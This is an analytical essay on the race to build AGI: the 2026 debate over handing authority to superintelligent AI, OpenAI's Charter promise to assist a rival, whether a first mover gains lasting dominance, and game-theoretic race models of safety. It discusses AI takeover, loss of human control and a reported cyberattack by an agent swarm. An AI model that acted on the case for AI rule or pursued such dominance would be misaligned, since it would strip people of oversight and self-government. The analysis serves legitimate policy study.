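In the autumn of 2026, executives at AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand power to superintelligent machines, even machines with good values. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised this idea in a lecture at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments. He thought people in the industry expected this because it seemed inevitable to them, not because they agreed it was good.

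In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views, Ball illustrates how competition could gradually end human control, one of the dangers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and decide how to spend money better than people can, even people who use AI. Human managers would only slow the company down, so they would have a strong reason to give up control.

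The writer Ruxandra Teslo found similar resignation in San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a man who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other option after superintelligence, and that it would be much better than everyone dying.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that unnamed sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, and that if AI can prevent disasters better than anybody, it may be unethical to refuse its control. Mills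 also described an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that presented the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He compared government by AI with autocracy, whose supporters have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". This treats self-government as valuable for its own sake, because he would keep it even if an AI could govern better.

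In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz finds that this reply matches Amodei's other public statements. He dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that Anthropic formally approved it. This supports Amodei's account of his own view, but Mills's sources may still be right about what Anthropic's employees believe.

Amodei distinguished governing from specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he often wants AI to do more by itself. This distinction is less clear for an army than for a car. Mills quotes an earlier interview in which Amodei said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. As in Ball's argument about companies, competition would push people to give up decisions they would prefer to keep.

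OpenAI then proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman gave human empowerment as the reason both for this limit and for continuing to build AI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, so the company wants limits that rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. It suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of the future.

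This proposal to limit AI's intelligence addresses a danger that alignment alone would not remove, but it would not stop the process Ball describes. The managers in his example hand over decisions because the AI runs the company better than they do, and an AI could do that without being vastly more intelligent than people. Keeping people in charge would also require rules about which decisions companies and governments may give to machines, however capable the machines are.

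Mowshowitz is against a handover too, but he thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative, writing in *AI #197* (2026) that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that people use aligned AI systems to monitor other systems and keep any misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting the speed of AI progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to do so. He considers the other alternatives he has seen either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only option he considers better than a handover is not building superintelligence.

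Human control does not guarantee a good future either. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* criticises Ball for defending human control while saying little about what people should do with it. It also warns that restricting AI to a trusted few could create a monopoly. People could stay in charge and still be cruel to one another, or settle for MacAskill's mediocre future. But as long as they stay in charge, they may be able to correct their mistakes, so even someone who does not value human control for its own sake has a reason to want it.

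This dispute makes it less clear what would count as "a Friendly AI future". If self-government is valuable for its own sake, a benevolent AI that ruled forever would be at best a partial success, and hurrying to build one would be harder to justify. Someone happy to live under such an AI has little reason to insist on building it personally, since a rival's AI with the same values would rule just as well. And if people hand over power because of competition, winning the race will not protect them unless the competition then ends or somebody limits it.

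### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that tests whether a company wants to be first only as a means to a good future. It worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

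A company that wants to be first only to secure a good future should find this promise easy to accept in principle. If a rival's victory would be at least as good as its own, the company gains nothing by beating the rival, and ending the race could give both more time for safety work. A company that wants to win for its own sake, or for the money and power, would have to give up its main goal to keep the promise.

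The test is weaker in practice because OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. It can always judge that another company is not careful enough or has the wrong values. Such a judgement might be honest, so a refusal to help would not prove that OpenAI wanted to win for its own sake. The promise would be more informative if OpenAI stated its standards in advance and let someone else judge whether a rival had met them.

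The promise was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but OpenAI had left it out of *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement of its aims. There Altman writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. A company can publish new principles without withdrawing an old promise, so Euronews (2026) went too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. *November update*, by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, compares several arrangements for the company and lists at least one that keeps the promise along with the rest of the Charter. Still, a promise that OpenAI leaves out of its current principles is unlikely to guide its daily decisions.

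It is also unclear how anyone would know when the promise applied. It applies only if another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so OpenAI could escape it by declaring that it had already built AGI. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI had not shown that its GPT-6 Astra model met the Charter's definition of AGI. The company had published excellent scores on exam-like tests but had left out its own test of economically valuable work in 44 occupations.

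Anthropic is an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Many people in the industry think it is the company closest to superintelligence, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprinted Axios report. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes reported negotiations between the two companies over a much smaller form of cooperation, in which they would test each other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Such tests could make both companies' models safer without requiring either company to stop competing.

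OpenAI says its pause in training its most capable models in September, made for the sake of safety, came at a "real competitive cost". This is some evidence that it does not put first place above everything else, but a company can pause for a few weeks and still expect to win. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, writes that organisations working with AI converge on bringing it about faster and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. If he is right, a company could begin by wanting first place as a means to a good future and gradually come to treat winning as the goal, without ever deciding to.

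## Whether the first to build AGI would gain lasting control

A developer that wants to be first, whether as a means or for its own sake, gains little if a rival catches up a few months later. The argument for racing needs first place to last, and its supporters usually expect something like this:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. The developer with the best systems improves them fastest, so a small lead becomes a large one.
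3. The leader uses its AI to speed up science and industry, and becomes far richer than everyone else.
4. Its wealth and new technology give it overwhelming military power.
5. It uses this power to stop anyone from ever challenging it, and its rule or its values become permanent.

Each step depends on the one before, except that a leader who could invent new weapons quickly might not have to get rich first.

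### One project against the world

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the best-known case that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo repeats a common description of this view, which Bostrom shared with Yudkowsky: one project's AI goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and leaves everyone else behind. On this view, even a short lead could be enough if the explosion took less time. More generally, *The polarity problem* states that a single AI system will probably become dominant if it gains power quickly compared with the time before the next such system appears.

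The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted part of this in the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the rest of the world. Without such a change, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. He noted that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. Its output would be $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of the world economy today. The leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so to produce as much they would need a smaller but still enormous increase in productivity.

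Newer versions of the claim rely less on one sudden leap. Rendall and colleagues quote a prediction from Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if developers keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that economies could plausibly grow by tens of per cent a year once robots can do physical work. He expects that within a decade at most, the leaders' economies would "trounce" the others', and robot factories could build billions of drones. He thinks a decisive military advantage would not require "godlike advances".

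### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anybody. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post its author calls speculative, explores this possibility.

Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size forever. AGI could change this, because a country could use its output to build more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, after t years, an output of

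Y = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table follows two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1, with k set at 0.01.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

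The formula gives infinite output in year 50, so no real economy could follow it to the end. But a country only needs its growth to keep speeding up for long enough to dominate the others. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Because other countries can trade with one another, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow all the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, so the rest of the world could outgrow it if every country had AGI. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half. American leadership in AI might raise the country's own share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses the same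 comparison, and describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover everything for itself, while the others can buy its products, take them apart and hire people who know how they work. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance.

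American AI companies would also have strong commercial reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so a company with an excellent AI could make a lot of money by selling its advice abroad. Its AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many such sales, at great cost to American companies. Forethought thinks this would take an unusually determined effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power in a coup, or by an alliance that extended today's export controls on chips to shut out authoritarian countries.

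A temporary economic lead would still not give a country permanent control, because the others would catch up once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a lead that others could not close by copying its technology. This is the clearest account of how growth could lead to lasting control, but it assumes that other countries would not stop the leader from taking those resources.

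A company would find all this harder than a country. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. If this capital doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. But Forethought estimates that soon after AGI, capital would take about a year to double. The company would then need almost nine years, during which it would have to keep its monopoly and persuade its government not to step in. Forethought adds that faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already improved itself far beyond AGI. Even so, someone who trusts a particular company to shape the future has to explain why its government would allow it to.

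### When a head start keeps growing

Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models the contest between a leading bloc and a following one. He tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. If hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change as follows:

change in quality gap = a × (quality gap) + b × (use gap)

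change in use gap = c × (quality gap) + d × (use gap)

The numbers a and d are negative if gaps tend to close on their own, for instance because the follower copies the leader. The number b measures how much developers learn from having their AI widely used, and c measures how much use increases when the AI is better. Even if each gap would tend to close on its own, both will grow when b × c is greater than a × d.

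In one of Sytsma's scenarios, a and d are both −0.2, while b and c are both 0.9. The leader's wide use of AI improves its AI, and better AI spreads further. The lead grows because b × c (0.81) is greater than a × d (0.04). In another scenario, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The follower catches up because b × c (0.005) is less than a × d (0.0625). If a is positive, a larger quality gap makes the gap grow faster, and Sytsma counts this as an intelligence explosion.

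He then ran thousands of simulations with different numbers. The follower caught up in only about 20 per cent of them. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. About 96 per cent of these hundredfold gaps involved an intelligence explosion. When there was an explosion, the gap took about ten years on average to become that large.

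Sytsma makes clear that these percentages are not probabilities. He drew the parameter a evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so almost 63 per cent of the simulations had an intelligence explosion built in. To set the top of that range, he assumed that only the leader automates AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up in software stays out of its rival's reach. People disagree about whether a leader could keep such an advantage to itself, and the simulations are better evidence about what follows if it can. A head start of two years instead of three months hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it made extreme gaps more common. Even a long lead eventually disappeared when the feedback was weak, though a short one was enough to stay ahead when the feedback was strong.

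The model also leaves out military power and alliances. It includes only two blocs and assumes that each can control its AI.

### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea that some level of AI gives its owner power over everybody below that level. They suggest imagining AI capabilities as a series of small steps. A country at step 30 might be able to dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. If so, reaching AGI first does not by itself give a country lasting control, because a rival that arrives soon afterwards can still defend itself.

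Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite two reasons to doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead. Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI into military dominance. An army still needs large numbers of weapons, and better AI would not instantly provide the factories to make them. Brundage and Werner (2025) point to diminishing returns. If each improvement takes much more computing power and data than the last, the leader has to work harder to move ahead than its rivals do to catch up. The rivals can also train their models on the leader's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could overcome diminishing returns if it kept finding more efficient ways to train its successors, but nobody knows whether those discoveries would run out.

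Kokotajlo tried to estimate how large a lead would have to be. He argued that, on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have defeated all the armies of 1910 combined. No country conquered the world, because no great power was ever 30 years ahead of the others. But he reasoned that if AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years' worth of progress would take between four months and three years. He thought a leading project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's, and he put the chance that a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage this way at 30 per cent or more.

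He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong." He concluded that when the leading project makes only a small fraction of the world's discoveries, keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up is very hard, almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

For example, suppose the leader is four months ahead when AI starts to make research ten times faster. If the follower can't speed up until its own AI is equally good, it works at the old speed for four months while the leader does 40 months' worth of work, so the lead grows. But if the methods that make research faster spread immediately, both speed up at once, and the lead shrinks in calendar time because the follower can do the four months of work that separated them in about 12 days.

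Grace argued in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. However hard a project races, it is therefore unlikely to pull far ahead before its AI can do most of the research.

### Theft and sabotage

A rival that can't keep up may steal the leader's work. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop the best-funded operations by foreign governments. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Until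 companies reach those levels, a skilled government may be able to erase most of a company's lead in one theft.

Stolen plans are less useful if progress becomes very fast. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that people leak secrets and spy at an ordinary human pace, even when AI is doing research a hundred times faster. At that speed, a plan stolen three months ago would be out of date by the equivalent of 25 years. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Stolen weights would be more useful than plans, because a copy of an AI that can do research can start improving itself. The thief would then be behind by only the time since the theft, as long as it also had enough chips.

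A rival with no AI of its own could still sabotage the leader. A country that feared domination could start a preventive war, but it could also secretly damage the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a successful attack of either kind could stop work at a data centre almost immediately. The leader would probably have copies of its weights elsewhere, so the attack would set it back only months, but its lead may be no longer than that. A company is also vulnerable to its own government. Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take over anyone else's.

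Rivals would have to act early. Sytsma simulated what happens if the follower tries to restrict the leader's chips and infrastructure once the leader is five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of cases with one. It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such restrictions.

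Even a large lead in weapons doesn't always bring lasting control. After 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. One member of the reading group suggested in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion that it could have used them to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army and most of its industry to Germany, and would not have collapsed after losing a few cities. A third member thought the Americans would not have gambled if they faced an even chance of destruction. Grace added that it would have been hard for any small group of those involved to take control. The United States never tried, and its monopoly ended in 1949. An AI with the wrong goals might be more willing to gamble, but then no country would have won the race.

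### What today's short leads imply

Leads in AI have recently been short. In a 2026 data insight, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, counted 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026. The typical leader held first place for about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the frontier.

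These figures show that companies have not been able to keep first place, but they are weaker evidence about countries, since one American company can overtake another without bringing China any closer. Sacks estimates that America leads by six to nine months, which is longer than seven weeks but far short of 30 years at today's speed. The figures also don't show how much better each new leader was than the last. Still, if first place already gave a company a growing advantage, it would be surprising for it to change hands every seven weeks.

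The best evidence that this could change comes from the laboratories themselves, which report that AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Amodei also gives this as the main reason for the recent acceleration. Rendall and colleagues think AI's large role in writing the code for new AI systems may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) find that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

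Suppose AI makes research 10 per cent faster, and this leads to better AI that makes it another 5 per cent faster, then another 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains would level off at a total of about 20 per cent. If each gain were larger than the last, they would continue until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limited them. AI can therefore do more and more of the work without causing an intelligence explosion, but modestly stronger feedback could start one.

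If the feedback stays below that point, reaching AGI a few weeks or months before others probably decides very little, because the runner-up would soon have AGI too and could protect itself and influence what happens next. Racing would then gain us little, since our victory can't be much better than a rival's if neither settles the future. Both sides would still give up safety by racing.

If progress does suddenly steepen, first place could matter enormously. If research ran a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution and the follower could not share the speed-up, a four-month lead would equal 33 years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo thought a country would need about that large a lead to conquer the world. But the advantage would go to whoever leads when progress steepens, and nobody knows when that will be. A company that takes first place today will probably have lost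 it several times by then. Developers are also most likely to lose control of their systems when progress steepens.

A lead could also grow slowly, as a rich country used its profits to buy more chips and build more factories than anyone else. Sytsma found that this could produce a hundredfold gap without an intelligence explosion, although it rarely did within 20 years. In that case, a country's industry and computing power would matter more than whether it built AGI a few months early, and its rivals would have years to respond.

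## Whether racing makes the winner's system less safe

Even a lasting lead is worth little to a developer that can't control what it builds. The first comparison of probabilities used invented numbers, with racing lowering the chance that our own victory would turn out well from 0.7 to 0.5. Racing, as defined here, means giving up some safety. The open questions are how much safety a developer gives up, and whether it can use its lead to recover that safety if it gets ahead.

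### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

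A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster, while one with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds. Someone who wanted only a good future and expected rivals to use AI equally well would have an enmity of 0. If every team felt that way, none would have a reason to skimp on safety.

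Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by d. The leader would like to be completely safe, but every precaution makes it easier for the second team to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − d to overtake, and it can work out whether this is worthwhile.

1. If it overtakes, its AI succeeds with a chance of about s − d, and it values that success at 1. Overtaking is therefore worth s − d.
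2. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with a chance of s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e. Letting the leader win is therefore worth s × (1 − e).
3. Overtaking is better if s − d is greater than s × (1 − e), which is true whenever s is greater than d/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by taking fewer precautions than the leader.

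Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

This result partly supports Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, who want a national lead partly for safety. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. But halving the enmity would have the same effect. Politicians who persuade two countries that losing would be as bad as extinction therefore make the winner's AI more dangerous, whichever country wins, even if the fear is justified. It might be, since a cruel dictatorship with a safe AI could be a terrible outcome.

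The lead in this model also comes from capability, so a team can't increase it by dropping precautions. The model is therefore a better argument for export controls on chips than for working faster and testing less.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down to work on safety without falling behind. A developer can do this alone, but only for as long as its lead lasts. If everyone races, nobody may get much of a lead, even if they all want one only so that they can burn it. The leading AI companies of recent years typically held first place for about seven weeks, so they would have had very little time to slow down for safety work before falling behind.

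### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less about the race. In one version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with precautions. If there are n teams and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount x, two things change:

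- Its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains x × s × e/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a chance of 1/n, so the team loses x/n.

Every team chooses the level of safety at which the gain and the loss balance, which is s = μ/(e × n), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike one another more and when skill matters less.

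The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A μ of 2 means that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as precautions.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding three teams makes a disaster more likely in every row. A disaster is also more likely when teams know more, particularly with two teams. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has no reason to be more reckless than usual.

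There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger slightly when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With an enmity of 0.5 and skill weighted at μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

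AI companies today release their models and publish test results, so each knows roughly how it compares with the others. They could keep more secrets, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also prevent the trust an agreement requires, and they are more hopeful about merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival would have reduced both the number of teams and the hostility between them.

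The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. In the model, every team has the same enmity and chooses its safety level once, and a reckless team faces no penalty except a disaster. Real companies also have to worry that customers, employees and governments may turn against them after a smaller accident. If two teams are equally capable, the formula for known capabilities gives a safety level of zero however little they dislike each other, which is hard to believe of real people.

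The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that a team can make its system completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, a team could take every known precaution and still fail. In that case, the leader would need time to discover new methods as well as to apply known ones.

### Why a shared disaster might deter nobody

The teams in that model do at least fear a disaster, and this stops some of them from dropping every precaution. Tan's model of a winner-takes-all race, in which the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out, shows how the fear could lose its effect near the end. Let V be the value of a safe AGI to whoever launches it, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each side and I the cost of launching. If the loser gets nothing, a developer's two choices are worth:

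launching first: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)·D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether the developer or its rival launches, so the developer should launch whenever π·V is greater than I. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 10 (V), has an 80 per cent chance of being safe (π) and costs 1 to launch (I), while a disaster would be a loss of 100 for each side. Launching is worth −13 and letting the rival launch is worth −20, so launching is better by 7. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000, the two choices would be worth −193 and −200, and launching would still be better by 7.

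A developer with no rival would not launch in either case, because doing nothing is worth zero and launching has an expected loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which rational competitors launch despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, the upper limit rises to about 251, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

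Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue, so the more terrible a nuclear war would be, the more reason it has to wait. But in Tan's race, a developer that waits doesn't avoid the disaster, because its rival launches an equally dangerous system.

The algebra is right, but it applies to the real world only under some strong assumptions:

- The rival will launch if we don't.
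- Its AI would be exactly as safe as ours.
- A disaster would cost both sides the same, whoever caused it.
- The loser gets little or nothing from a safe AGI.

The result depends mostly on the rival launching. Were the rival willing to wait if we did, we would be choosing between −13 and zero, and would hold back. Waiting would also help both sides, since AGI in Tan's model becomes safer the longer developers work on safety. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which two sides choose before a race begins. In that model, both sides can keep holding back if the harm from a misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of going first.

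In an example Carlsmith gives, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if we build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if our competitor does, and 10 per cent if neither of us rushes. Rushing lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if our competitor is rushing, but raises it by 40 if it isn't. In this example, being more careful than a competitor matters much less than whether anyone is rushing.

Tan then considers a developer who thinks its own AI would be safer than the rival's. Launching first now has an additional benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium":

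D × (our chance of a safe AGI − the rival's chance)

If we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster and the rival has a 70 per cent chance, the premium on winning is 10 when the loss from a disaster is 100, and 100 when the loss is 1,000. The people most afraid of a disaster and most confident that they would avoid it therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. The formula restates the original argument for finishing a Friendly AI first.

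The premium is a real benefit if the developer is right that it is safer than its rival. But several developers may each believe they are the safest, and at most one can be right. Hurrying can also destroy the premium. If the careful developer in the example rushes until its own chance falls to 70 per cent, it no longer has a safety advantage to justify the rush. The premium is negative when the rival is safer, so a developer that applies the formula honestly must sometimes stand aside.

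Tan predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race, since it would only convince developers that D is larger. In 2026, Amodei gave a cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, which counts somewhat against Tan's prediction. Tan could answer that calling for a slower pace is easier than letting a rival launch first.

He proposes two ways to change the incentives. One would require developers to deposit a large sum, which they would lose if they launched an AGI without an independent safety certificate. The other would require the winner to share its gains with the loser. In the first example, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of the prize for the competitors to wait as long as would be best for them jointly. Sharing might work between companies under the same government, but it is harder to see who would enforce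 it once the winner could dominate everyone else.

### Keeping safety ahead of capability

Carlsmith has a model of AI safety that allows for new discoveries. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its "safety range" extends to the most powerful AI that it could build and deploy safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, and three things help it to do so:

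- Safety progress extends the range.
- Risk evaluation tells the developer where the frontier and the limit of the range are.
- Capability restraint keeps the frontier from moving past the limit.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some of the ground is covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp to melt the slime and a weak torch to find it, and they can stand still until the way is clear. Racing takes away the option of standing still and puts several parties in the same cave, where one party's mistake can poison the others.

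If alignment research needs advanced AI, as supporters of racing claim, developers can't extend the safety range much unless the frontier moves too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that findings about weak systems may not hold for stronger ones. They also cite OpenAI's former plan to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety that follows the stages of Anthropic's safety policy, similarly states that the ability to do safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology".

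Safety researchers need good models to study, which gives a company a reason to stay near the front of AI development, although in principle its researchers could study a competitor's models. This need for access isn't a reason to speed up the field as a whole. The argument for speed also requires the claim that time is worth little unless it brings better models.

A small addition to Carlsmith's model lets us test how much depends on this claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit of the safety range starts 10 points above the frontier. Each point of new capability extends the range by half a point, because researchers have a better AI to study and work with. Time alone may also extend it by 2 points a year, as researchers run long experiments and check one another's results. The table shows how many points capability can rise before it leaves the safety range.

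| Growth in capability | If time adds 2 points a year | If time adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points a year | 27 | 20 |
| 8 points a year | 40 | 20 |
| 4 points a year | No limit | 20 |

If capability rises by 8 points a year, for example, the range grows by 6, 4 from better models and 2 from time. The frontier gains 2 points a year on the range, so it crosses the limit after five years, when capability has risen by 40 points. If capability rises by 16 points a year, the frontier crosses after 20 months. At 4 points a year it never crosses, because the range grows just as fast.

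If time adds anything to the safety range, slowing down lets developers build more capable AI before it becomes unsafe. Otherwise, slowing down only postpones the moment when AI becomes unsafe. Supporters of speed therefore have to show either that almost nothing except better models helps safety research, or that each point of capability extends the safety range by at least one point. Showing that better models help is not enough, because that is true in every row of the table. The second condition would make racing safe, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that many commentators think safety research is advancing much more slowly than capabilities.

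There are good reasons to think time matters for alignment. Carlsmith expects AI systems to help a great deal with alignment research, but points out that the time available still matters even if they do most of it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic wrote that it could easily take many years to understand alignment well enough to be confident that a powerful model was aligned. They thought it unlikely that anyone would succeed adequately in time, partly because of competition in the industry.

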